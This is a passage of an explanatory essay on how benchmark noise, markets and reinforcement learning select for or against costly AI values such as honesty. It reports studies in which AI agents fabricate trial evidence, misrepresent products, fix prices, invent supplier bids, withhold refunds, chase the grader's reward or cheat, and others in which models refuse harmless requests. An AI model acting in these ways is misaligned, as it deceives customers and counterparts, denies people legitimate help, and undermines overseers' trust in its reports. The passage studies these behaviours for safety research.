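The smallest figures are rough, because the formula assumes a large sample. Trying each question several times reduces the number of questions needed but requires more computing. Ten tries at each of 3,300 questions takes 33,000 answers, nearly twice as many as one try at each of 18,000.

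Few benchmarks are close to this large. SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of whether agents can fix real software problems, has 500 tasks. On the same assumptions, even unlimited tries at those tasks would reliably reveal only gaps of about 1.8 points or more. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, but Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that it was still too small to separate four of the nine neighbouring pairs in its top ten, or six of the nine after accounting for correlated results on questions from the same subject. Across 40 comparisons on another leaderboard, pairing typically cut the number of questions needed by a factor of 2.15, about as much as the table suggests.

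### Noise in real evaluations

The formula assumes that the two tests differ only in the agents. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary when the same agent repeats the same test. They ran three models with two sets of tools on SWE-bench Verified, ten times in each configuration. The best and worst scores for the same configuration were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. Setting the models' randomness to zero didn't make the scores more consistent. In one case, two runs of the same model produced identical reasoning for 93 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), then one continued with "Let me search" and failed the task, while the other continued with "Let me check" and solved it.

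The typical standard deviation was 1.5 points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 1-point improvement with that much noise takes 36 runs per agent. By the same calculation, detecting a 0.1-point improvement would take about 3,500 runs per agent, and the result would apply only to those 500 tasks.

How much scores vary between runs depends on the test. *AgentLens* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point index across five runs of one coding agent. Half of its 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others, and nearly all the rest passed every time. Scores on small tests vary much more. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs on mathematics tests, one of which had only 30 questions.

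The wording of the prompt also affects scores. Bjarnason and colleagues cite several studies in which changes to spacing, punctuation or the order of examples shifted performance substantially. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, differed by 6 points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. A developer can keep the prompt and computing resources the same for two agents, but a customer comparing published scores usually can't.

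Some of the tasks are also faulty. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. If 30% of tasks are broken and both agents always fail them, a developer needs about 43% more tasks to get the same information. But repairing Terminal-Bench raised scores by up to 12 points and left the order of 19 agents almost unchanged, so a benchmark with many faulty tasks can still detect large differences between agents.

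Values that come from training are harder to test than values that come from an instruction, because the developer has to compare two training recipes, and the same recipe gives a different model each time. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that repeating a recipe with a different random seed produced about twice as much variation as the error bar people usually quote. Adding test questions doesn't reduce this variation. If the standard deviation between training runs were 1 point, a developer would have to train about 16 models with the value and 16 without it to detect a 1-point drop in performance. Detecting a 0.1-point drop would take nearly 1,600 of each, which no developer of large models is going to train.

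### Votes, live trials and sales

On Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. If users preferred the lean agent 51% of the time, establishing this would take about 20,000 votes comparing the two agents. If they preferred it 50.1% of the time, it would take about two million.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2025 test in which two identical copies of one model, entered without the organisers' knowledge, scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) reports similar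 results in six other sets of comparisons after adding, removing or reversing under 1% of the comparisons. The last two teams looked for the votes that would most affect the ranking, so random changes would have less effect. But a gap that a handful of votes can reverse is too small to show that the honest agent is worse.

Large firms can do much better with live trials, in which they randomly assign real jobs to two versions of a product. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists such trials alongside benchmarks and monitoring as ways to improve its coding agent. Each job goes to only one version, so the first row of the table applies. A firm that handles ten million claims a year could detect a 1-point gap in two or three days and a 0.1-point gap in about eight months. A firm that handles ten thousand claims a year would need over six years to detect the 1-point gap and 660 years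 to detect the 0.1-point gap.

These estimates assume that the firm knows which jobs went well. A benchmark has a marking scheme, but in live work the firm may have only complaints and appeals to go on. Results from the same client may also be correlated. Miller found that related questions made the true margin of error up to three times as large as the simple formula implies, so reaching the same precision could take up to nine times as many questions.

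Sales are a much worse signal. With the 20% growth volatility assumed earlier, a firm that grows 1 percentage point faster is probably ahead only after about 2,200 years, so nobody could identify a 1% cost from a few years of revenue.

Customers can, however, compare fixed prices exactly. An insurer can see that one agent charges $101 a job and another charges $100. If both agents instead charge for the computing they use, the insurer needs statistics to compare them. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) treats cost, like quality, as varying from run to run. If the cost of processing a claim has a standard deviation of $50, the insurer would have to try each agent on about 390 claims to detect an average difference of $10, 39,000 to detect $1, and 3.9 million to detect ten cents.

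### Selection below the limit of detection

A gap can influence choices even if nobody can prove it exists. Suppose a thousand insurers each run the two agents once on their own 500 tasks and buy whichever scores higher. None of them gets good evidence of a gap, but if the gap is 1 point, about 680 buy the lean agent and 320 the honest one. If it is 0.1 points, the split is about 520 to 480. If the insurers all use the same leaderboard instead, they all buy the same agent, and with a 0.1-point gap there is a 48% chance that it is the honest one.

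In bacteria, natural selection can act on differences far too small for anyone to measure. Gallet, Cooper and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring selection coefficients below 10⁻³*, measured selection coefficients to a precision of 0.02% by growing mutant and normal *E. coli* together in large populations, counting very large samples of cells by machine and repeating the experiment many times. The drift threshold in free-living bacteria is about one part in 100 million, which is 20,000 times smaller. Selection doesn't require anyone to compare the cells, because each cell's growth contributes to the result. The coefficients also varied between repeats by more than drift could explain, a variation similar to training noise.

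AI agents spread mostly because somebody compares them and chooses one. When thousands of buyers choose independently, their errors partly cancel, as chance effects do in a large population of bacteria. But a developer who picks one model for everyone can end up basing that choice on a single noisy test.

### Choosing the luckiest

Developers often test many versions of a model and release the one with the highest score. That score is usually too high, because the winner tends to be lucky as well as good. Singh and colleagues found that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. In their own experiment, identical copies of a model had scores with margins of error of about 20 points either way. If those are 95% margins, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points above its true level.

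Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues (2026), in *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest*, modeled what happens when this process repeats. Each offspring inherits its parent's quality with a small random change, and those with the highest scores (quality plus luck) become the next parents. Selecting fewer parents speeds up improvement up to a point. Beyond that it slows improvement, because the passing score is so high that even the best offspring need luck to reach it, and most of the very lucky offspring are mediocre, since mediocre offspring are far more numerous. The paper presents this as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

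In the case the researchers solved mathematically, this happens only if luck varies more than the inherited changes do. A developer choosing among versions of one model could easily meet that condition. If the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of half a point, and a run of the test has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, luck varies three times as much as quality. Under the formula, the best number to keep is then roughly the square root of the number tested, or about 316 out of 100,000, so a developer who keeps only the top scorer is selecting far too strongly.

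This gives a costly value some protection, but choosing the best of many versions weakens it. Suppose a developer tests ten honest and ten lean versions that are otherwise equal, with the same 1.5 points of noise, and keeps the top scorer. If honesty lowers the expected score by 1 point, an honest version wins about 21% of the time, compared with 32% when the developer tests only one of each. If honesty lowers it by 0.1 points, an honest version wins about 47% of the time, so even this small cost becomes a handicap of about 13% per round.

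It also makes drift much stronger, because every later version descends from one or a few winners. Talyigás and colleagues estimate, by analogy with a similar model, that when luck varies three times as much as quality, the effective population is about three, however many candidates there are. That puts the drift threshold at about a third. By this rough comparison, a 0.1-point cost is below the threshold and a 1-point cost is well above it.

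### Costs that appear on a bill

So far, competition has acted on a value only through outcomes such as scores, votes or sales. This is blind selection, because nobody needs to know why one agent did better. An engineer can also cut a cost deliberately, as the finance director does by ending the honest firm's checks, even if the cost is far smaller than 1% of revenue. Suppose the claims agent uses 50,000 tokens per claim and spends 50 of them checking its letters for misleading sentences. Deleting the check saves 0.1% of the tokens on every claim, and the engineer can see this from a single bill.

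Deliberate removal depends on whether the saving is worth the effort. At $100 a claim, a 0.1% saving is worth $1 million a year to a firm with ten million claims and $1,000 to a firm with ten thousand. The smaller firm might reasonably leave the check alone. An engineer may also keep it because the firm cares about honesty, whereas blind selection operates regardless of what anyone wants.

Noise makes deliberate removal a greater threat to the value, because a firm can be certain of the saving from deleting the check but may be unable to see the harm. If the check reduces the share of misleading letters from 0.2% to 0.1%, a test would need about 23,500 letters from each version to show the reduction, and someone would have to read them all and recognise the misleading ones. A firm that runs a smaller test will probably find no significant difference and conclude that the check was a waste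 of money.

The costs of a value therefore differ in how exposed they are:

| Cost | Itemised or diffuse | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tokens for checking drafts, or a second model that monitors the first | Itemised | The computing bill |
| Extra waiting time | Itemised | Timing logs |
| Testing and human review before release | Itemised | Budgets and schedules |
| Open refusals | Mostly itemised | A count of refused jobs |
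| Slightly weaker performance after training | Diffuse | Large tests of many trained models |
| Profitable options the agent silently passes over | Diffuse | Comparison with a lean agent |

Refusals are easy to count because they are explicit. Terminal-Bench, for example, attributes most of the remaining errors in version 4.0 to models refusing tasks or exceeding their token limits. But when an agent simply writes an accurate letter, there is no record that it could have written a misleading one.

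Developers can train a value such as honesty into a model instead of adding a check or a 200-token instruction to every job. This replaces a recurring charge with a diffuse loss of performance and a training cost they have already paid, so nobody can save money by deleting the check or instruction.

A determined firm can also detect a diffuse cost. Passing up $100 on one claim in a thousand costs an average of ten cents a claim, and the firm would need millions of claims to detect that from total spending. But it could run a lean agent on 10,000 old claims the honest agent has already handled, and look for letters where the two disagree about what to tell the claimant. It would find about ten cases worth $100 each, among other disagreements that are only noise. This is much harder with human staff because, as Wang points out, people can't completely forget their previous thoughts and answer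 the same question afresh.

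## How much values cost current AI systems

Published measurements of how much a value lowers an AI system's performance range from no detectable loss to a loss of half its score on a set of reasoning tests. The large losses come mostly from crude training, and newer methods have cut the loss on ordinary tasks to about 1%. Honesty probably lowers performance far more on tasks where lying helps, but fewer researchers have measured that.

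### Training a model to refuse

Most studies compare a model's test scores before and after safety training. A drop in scores is called an alignment tax, which Askell and colleagues first studied in 2021, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). Lin and colleagues later found that training on human ratings made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general questions. Merging models was the best remedy they tried, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025).

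Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, looked for the same loss in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They trained the 32-billion-parameter model s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. When the same short piece of reasoning came before every refusal, the model's average score on three tests of mathematics and science fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the score of the model it had been built from. With SafeChain, a version of the training data with longer reasoning, the score fell only to 56.3%. But the short reasoning reduced harmful answers much more, from 60% of harmful test questions to 0.8%, compared with 31% for SafeChain.

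Two other models in the study don't fit this pattern of greater safety with greater loss of reasoning. LIMO lost 8 points on a science test after SafeChain training and became no safer. DeepSeek-32B lost only 1 point, though its safety improved less than s1.1's. SafeChain's examples came from a DeepSeek model, so Huang and colleagues suspect that training does less damage when the examples resemble what the model would have written itself. Since LIMO gained no safety, its loss reflects bad training rather than a tradeoff between safety and reasoning. Training in this study took under fifteen minutes on eight processors.

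Later methods try to stop safety training from overwriting other skills. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) treats the tax as a kind of forgetting and reduces it by adjusting each training update. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use a similar adjustment. Let *g* be the update that would most improve safety and *r* the one that would most improve reasoning. If the two conflict, meaning that their dot product *g·r* is negative, the method replaces *g* with

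*g* − (*g·r* / *r·r*) *r*

This removes the part of the safety update that directly opposes reasoning and keeps the rest. It protects reasoning only approximately, because each update is a step of finite size and small losses can build up over many steps.

This method lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge from 65.5% to 64.8%. Five rival methods lowered it to between 60.0% and 63.5%. A 14-billion-parameter model's average rose from 73.3% to 73.8%, but that gain depends on one extra correct answer in a 30-question mathematics contest. The largest model, with 671 billion parameters, lost 1.3 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

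These small losses could understate how much safety training reduces performance. Sun and colleagues mixed reasoning problems into the safety training, so their models got practice that the original models didn't. A competitor would give its models the same practice and skip the safety training. If the practice raised scores by 2 points and the safety training lowered them by 2, the comparison with the original model would show no loss.

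Other work also suggests that the tax depends heavily on the method. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text to a model's early training data had only a marginal effect on its general abilities. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) instead measures how often a model gives essentially the same answer ten times in a row, which happened on 4.0% of questions with one training recipe and 0.5% with another. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other.

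### Refusing harmless requests

A model can lose customers by refusing to help them, even if it keeps all its skill at mathematics. Sun and colleagues measured how often models refused harmless requests that look dangerous. The original model refused 5% of them. After safety training with two earlier methods, STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1, models refused 35% and 65%. With the new method, the model at first refused 48%. Adding harmless requests of this kind to the training data reduced this to 22%, while the model's average safety score fell from 99% to 96%.

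Part of this cost comes from crude training, since a few thousand better examples removed half of it. Some of it may be inherent, because a locksmith and a burglar can ask the same question in the same words. A model that refuses the burglar must also refuse the locksmith, unless it can learn more about who is asking.

The cost to a business depends on how often such requests come up. The improved model refused about 18 percentage points more of them than the original. If one insurance claim in a hundred resembles fraud closely enough to be one of these requests, the agent loses about 0.18% of its jobs. An agent that answers questions about poisons or computer security would lose far more.

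### When lying wins the sale

None of these tests rewards a model for lying, so they don't measure how much a model loses by being honest when lying would help it. El and Zou (2025) came closer in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between two versions of each message, and the researchers trained the models on the winning versions. In some runs, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

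After this training, Llama won 55.9% of simulated sales against its earlier version. Human participants also preferred its pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, a relative increase of 14%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand.

The extra lies were too few to explain most of the gain. Even if each had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would have added only 0.32 percentage points to the win rate, out of a gain of 5.93. If the whole gain came from lying, honesty would handicap Llama by 21%. If lying contributed only what the extra lies could have won, the handicap is at most 1.3%. The true figure could be higher if the model that flagged the lies missed most of them. Lies may have mattered more on social media, where the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to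 4.8%. This increase could account for up to 3.1 points of a 7.5-point gain. But Llama's posts also became more popular, even though its disinformation fell.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. The models still gained popularity, but their misconduct rose less consistently. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% on average, disinformation in elections didn't change, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Competition often made the models less honest, but much of what they learned was ordinary salesmanship.

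Measuring how much honesty reduces a model's success requires training a second model to win without lying. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) came close to doing this in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. Their models played prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and argued before a simulated juror who began with a 10% belief in guilt. Before training, two Qwen models raised this to 59% and 47%. After training that rewarded only persuasion, both raised it to 96%, but they also invented more than six pieces of evidence per trial, up from about one.

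Wei and colleagues then subtracted points for fabrication, coercion and other forbidden tactics. The best version of this training began with examples of honest persuasion from a stronger model, and it made the models 31% and 49% more persuasive than at the start. If the starting points were about the same as before, the juror's belief reached roughly 74% and 65%, and the penalty reduced the models' persuasive effect by 25% and 36%. The models still used the forbidden tactics, but 60–72% less.

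The training method still explains some of this, because the larger model gained only 26% when it began without the examples. Logical argument was also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, so an honest model may have more to learn. But sticking to the evidence does put a prosecutor with a weak case at a disadvantage that no training method can remove. The result might reverse if the juror could check the claims and penalize invented evidence.

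In *Evolving Deception* (2026), however, AI agents bidding for contracts deceived more when they were permitted to, but didn't win more often. According to the summary of that study in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents that could rewrite their own instructions developed ways of misrepresenting their abilities that did win more contracts. The cost of honesty can therefore grow as rivals get better at lying.

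### A year of vending machines

In Vending-Bench, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, buying stock, setting prices and answering complaints. The main score is its final balance, averaged over five runs according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other.

*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, May 2026), subtitled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", reports that Opus 4.8 earned much less than Opus 4.7 on the company's benchmark. Andon Labs found none of the lying or power-seeking it had seen in earlier Claude models, though Opus 4.8 still fixed prices. But Opus 4.8 also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did and often left its machine mostly empty, and neither failure has anything to do with scruples. Scruples might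 explain only why it bargained less well than Opus 4.7, which talked suppliers down to about half the price. Some Claude models have invented rival quotes in such negotiations, and Andon Labs doesn't separate the effect of bluffing from that of bargaining skill.

Later results point the other way. In five Arena runs the next month, Claude Fable 5 started every price-fixing scheme and finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). GPT-5.5 never agreed to fix prices. An Andon Labs co-founder told Sources, in *What happens when AI runs a store*, that GPT-5.5 was "basically clean" and won an Arena round by charging less. Customers there nearly always buy the cheapest drink, so a cartel that raises its prices loses sales to sellers outside it, and refusing to join increased profit on balance.

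In July, Claude Opus 5 set a single-player record of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. TechFeed reports that it came second in the Arena with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400.

Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied 2,583 emails between agents in 20 Arena runs. They classed 12.6% as misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. Models that earned more on their own weren't more likely to send such emails. But the study covered only 13 models, which differ greatly in skill, so a 5% cost of honesty could easily go undetected.

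Many of the false claims, which made up about 65% of the misaligned emails, also look like carelessness. The most common kind was about payments, and agents could have checked all 137 of those claims against their bank records. An agent that stops making such mistakes gives up no profitable lies and only has to do the checking.

Adding up what particular lies earned would give a better estimate. According to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.6 saved "hundreds of dollars" by not paying refunds and got a 40% discount by lying to a supplier. It finished with about $8,018. If the refunds came to $400, paying them would have cost 5% of its final balance, before counting sales to any customers who might have come back.

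### Average costs and rare ones

All these figures are averages, which can hide very different risks. Suppose honesty reduces a firm's growth by an average of one percentage point a year. The firm might lose that much every year, or it might have a 2% chance each year of turning down a dishonest deal worth half its size. In the second case, there is an 82% chance that the firm goes ten years without being offered such a deal and loses nothing. But if the deal comes up and a rival takes it, the honest firm may never catch up. A benchmark of ordinary tasks wouldn't include such a deal, so a tax near zero on that benchmark is weak evidence that this risk is small.

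AI agents may also have more reason to misbehave when business is bad. Li and colleagues found that agents with little stock had 1.58 times the odds of sending a misaligned email, although the link weakened when other AI models classified the emails. Falling revenue had no clear effect. If lies are most useful in a shortage, honesty costs a firm most when it can least afford it, which makes bankruptcy more likely than the average cost of honesty suggests.

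### The measured costs against the thresholds

The table applies Kimura's formula to two types that start with half the market each. It uses effective populations of 5, 10,000, and 58, the last of which corresponds to 20% growth volatility in the earlier illustration. The percentages in brackets are the costly type's chance of taking over, so 50% means the cost has no effect. "Negligible" means a chance of at least 40%, and "decisive" means less than 10%.

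| Measured cost | Size | Five competitors | Ten thousand competitors | 20% growth volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-refusal training, s1.1-32B (Huang and colleagues) | 49% of reasoning score | Decisive (8%) | Decisive | Decisive |
| SafeChain training, same model | 11% of reasoning score | Moderate (36%) | Decisive | Decisive (0.2%) |
| Newer training, 7B and 671B models (Sun and colleagues) | 1.0–1.5% of test score | Negligible (48–49%) | Decisive | Moderate (29–35%) |
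| Newer training, 14B model | None found | Negligible | Unknown | Unknown |
| Extra refusals, if 1 job in 100 looks harmful | 0.18% of jobs | Negligible (50%) | Decisive | Negligible (47%) |
| Fewer misleading sales pitches, Llama (El and Zou) | At most 1.3% of sales | Negligible (48%) | Decisive at 1.3% | Moderate (32%) |
| Penalised persuasion, if every job is persuasion (Wei and colleagues) | 25–36% of effect | Moderate (14–22%) | Decisive | Decisive |
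| The same, if 1 job in 100 is persuasion | 0.25–0.36% | Negligible (50%) | Decisive | Negligible (45–46%) |
| Paying refunds, Opus 4.6, if worth $400 (Claude World) | 5% of final balance | Negligible (44%) | Decisive | Decisive (5%) |

Every row of the table relies on a guess about how much a worse result slows growth. The table assumes that losing 1% of a score, of sales or of a balance slows growth by 1% a round, or by 1 percentage point a year in the last column. This is most reasonable for the vending balance, which is already money, and least reasonable for the reasoning tests, since an insurer may not care how well its claims agent does at contest mathematics. The assumption could overstate the effect, since lasting productivity gaps hardly affected growth among manufacturers. It could also understate it, since even a small gap could matter a great deal if every buyer picks whichever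 agent tops a leaderboard.

The ten-thousand column depends less on the guess about how strongly growth responds. A cost counts as negligible in that column only if it is below about 0.004%, so most of these costs would remain decisive even if growth responded only a tenth as strongly as the table assumes. The 14B model's result is "unknown" there rather than "negligible" because none of these experiments could detect a loss as small as 0.004%.

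## How training selects among an AI model's behaviours

In a training run, the different answers one model could give compete with each other, and the cost of a value is the reward the model loses by acting on it. A scoring rule called the grader sets the rewards, and each update makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, has the model write several answers to each question and compares each answer only with the others in that group. It subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

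Training makes the better answers more likely, along with whatever traits they share. Suppose the claims agent writes eight letters about one claim, and the three with the highest rewards all happen to be curt. The update makes curt letters more likely, even though the grader doesn't reward curtness.

### The Price equation for one update

Soubki and colleagues derived a Price equation that gives the exact change in such a trait's level from an update. Their population consists of question-answer pairs, and each pair's share of the population is its probability. Each pair has a trait score *s*, which might be 1 for an honest letter and 0 for a misleading one. The trait's level *T* is the average score, E[*s*].

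An update multiplies each pair's probability by some factor *w*. The probabilities add up to one both before and after, so the average of *w* is one. If the update also changes a pair's score by Δ*s*, the new level is

new *T* = E[*w*(*s* + Δ*s*)] = E[*ws*] + E[*w*Δ*s*]

Now subtract the old level, E[*s*]. Because *w* averages one, E[*ws*] − E[*s*] is the covariance of *w* and *s*, which leaves the Price equation:

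Δ*T* = Cov(*w*, *s*) + E[*w*Δ*s*]

The covariance measures selection. If half the letters are honest, and an update makes each honest letter 5% less likely and each misleading one 5% more likely, the covariance is −0.025 and the honest share falls from 50% to 47.5%.

The other term, transmission, measures change in the trait score of a given answer. It is zero for any trait visible in the text, because a misleading letter is equally misleading whichever version of the model wrote it. It can matter for traits inside the model. Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features (patterns of activity in the model's processing) while a small model was trained on maths word problems. Over the first three updates, selection raised the level of one feature by about 0.10, but transmission lowered it by about 0.15, so the level fell overall.

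The equation holds for any update, so its agreement with experiments shows only that the researchers measured the terms well. The equation also can't be used to forecast a training run, because *w* depends on what the model is like after the update.

### Traits that spread without earning a reward

A trait can rise or fall because it correlates with something the grader rewards. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking", after the way a neutral gene can spread alongside a useful one.

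Training can make a trait more or less common even when the trait has no effect on reward, if it is correlated with something that does. The first demonstration used a table of 512 questions, each with 16 possible answers that were equally likely at the start. Each answer had a hidden quality that set its chance of earning a reward, and each either had the trait or lacked it. The researchers varied how strongly the trait was correlated with quality. Over 2,000 updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, although the rewards were the same in every version.

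The researchers then trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a user's suggested answer, which was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The grader rewarded only correct answers. After 100 updates, they tested whether changing one wrong suggestion to another changed the model's answer. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. Models trained with less accurate suggestions, or none, hardly followed them.

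In this experiment, copying a suggestion that is right half the time is rewarded half the time, which helps a model that is bad at arithmetic, whereas the trait in the table brought no reward. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a grader can reward flattery by accident than that harmless, unrewarded traits spread in language models.

The internal features come closer to the bystander case. Features that initially correlated with correct answers mostly became stronger, and those that correlated with wrong answers became weaker. Most of this change happened within the first five updates, but the model's accuracy kept improving after that.

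OLMo 3, an open model with published saved copies from each stage of training, may be an example at larger scale. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that the model's remarks about being tested roughly doubled after about three more weeks of reinforcement learning on the same data. That stage rewards verifiably correct answers, so the remarks may have hitchhiked alongside the rewarded behaviour. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another route, in which traits pass from a judge model to the model it scores, even when the answers are only syllables or numbers.

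Chance could also explain a change seen in a single run. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained the same small model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order. After 600 updates, the resulting models differed widely, and one called itself the Guardian Angel of China. The models chose their own rewards, which probably amplified early chance differences, so runs with an ordinary grader should vary less.

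### How fast a costly behaviour declines

Predicting a whole run requires an assumption about *w*. The simplest is the replicator form, in which each update multiplies a behaviour's probability by e^(*η* × reward) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Here *η* is an effective learning rate, which measures how far one point of reward shifts the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds). If honesty costs *c* points of reward, dividing the honest probability by the lean one cancels the rescaling, which gives

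log-odds after *n* updates = starting log-odds − *n* × *η* × *c*

The odds rule applies here too, with a handicap of about *η* × *c* per update. A behaviour's log-odds are zero at a 50% share and −4.6 at a 1% share, so falling from 50% to 1% takes about 4.6/(*η* × *c*) updates.

The effective rate *η* differs from the learning rate that developers set. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) shows that reinforcing one answer also changes the probability of others, and that the size of the change depends on how similarly the answers respond to changes in the model's parameters. If honest letters respond similarly, rewarding or penalising one of them shifts them all, and *η* is larger.

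Suppose a claims agent earns one point for each claim it settles, and that honest letters settle 69% of claims and misleading letters 70%. The cost of honesty is then 0.01 points per claim on average. With an illustrative learning rate *η* of 0.1, the share of letters that are honest falls from 50% to 1% in about 4,600 updates.

But each update uses only 128 letters, half of them honest, so luck gives the measured gap in success a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, eight times the true gap. About 45% of updates therefore favour honesty. As among firms, the cumulative effect of selection grows faster than that of luck, and here the two are equal after about 66 updates.

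| Cost in reward | Updates to fall from 50% to 1% | Honest share after 1,000 updates | Updates before selection matches luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 460 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 4,600 | 27% | 66 |
| 0.001 | 46,000 | 47.5%, give or take 6 points | 6,600 |

In the last row, a run of 1,000 updates is too short for the cost to stand out from luck. In general, while the two behaviours are about equally common, luck outweighs any cost smaller than

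√(0.84 / total answers in the run)

The threshold above which competition eliminates a cost does not depend on the effective learning rate, which scales luck and selection equally. A run of 1,000 updates with 128 answers each has a threshold of about 0.26 percentage points of success. With ten million answers, the threshold is about 0.03 points. Because a training run can include millions of answers, it can act on a cost that a developer's benchmark would miss. Comparing only answers to the same question, as GRPO does, lowers the noise somewhat by cancelling differences in difficulty between questions.

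A costly behaviour may decline more slowly than the replicator form implies. In Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, the update to each behaviour depends on its advantage multiplied by its probability. As honest letters become rare, training therefore has fewer chances to discourage honesty. With two behaviours, honesty takes about 54/(*η* × *c*) updates to fall from 50% to 1%, nearly twelve times as many as under the replicator form.

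Geodesic uses this model to compare doing a task properly, which succeeds 80% of the time, with cheating, which always earns the reward. If cheating is rare enough at the start, the AI first learns to do the task properly, then switches to cheating with enough further training. Stopping before the switch can therefore produce an AI that does the task properly, even though cheating earns more. But with small batches and large updates, a few lucky samples can make the AI learn to cheat early.

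### Honest for the reward

Two models can write the same honest letters for different reasons. One might aim to inform the claimant, and the other to write whatever it expects the grader to reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards honesty, both models receive the same reward, so training can't select between them on that basis. If the grader sometimes rewards a misleading letter, the reward-seeker has an advantage.

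*Physics of RL*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, models when reward-seeking would spread. On each attempt at a task, the AI either seeks reward by reasoning about the grader or relies on a habit specific to that task. Both approaches improve with practice and can eventually earn full reward. Reward-seeking wins if it starts sufficiently better than the habit or improves much faster.

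The variety of training tasks matters because practice on one task can help with others. A habit that helps with writing claims letters may be useless for fixing software, whereas working out what a grader wants could help with both. In the post's simulations, reward-seeking took over even when it was initially very rare, as long as enough different tasks were added. The rarer it was at the start, the more tasks it needed, and the relationship was close to a straight line on log-log axes.

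This result assumes that reward-seeking earns more on average at the start and transfers between tasks at least as well as the habits do. The mathematical model also leaves out penalties for long reasoning. One commenter objected that if reward-seeking works only by drawing on task-specific skill, an AI model might do better to improve that skill than to spend extra reasoning on the grader. The post warns against taking the details too seriously, and notes that the same mathematics applies to any way of thinking that helps across many tasks, so honesty could also spread if it earned more reward in enough kinds of training.

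Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors at four organisations, develops this line of work into a framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. The Price equation measures how much selection changed a trait, but a developer who wants to prevent the change also needs to know its source. The framework measures the training pressures that make a trait more common, and the researchers tested it on several models and training methods. They hope such measurements will let others test arguments about how traits spread, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

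In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for reward-seeking in saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained two versions of each copy on invented documents. In the first version's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The second version's documents reversed these preferences. If a model cares mainly about the grader, its behaviour should differ between the versions.

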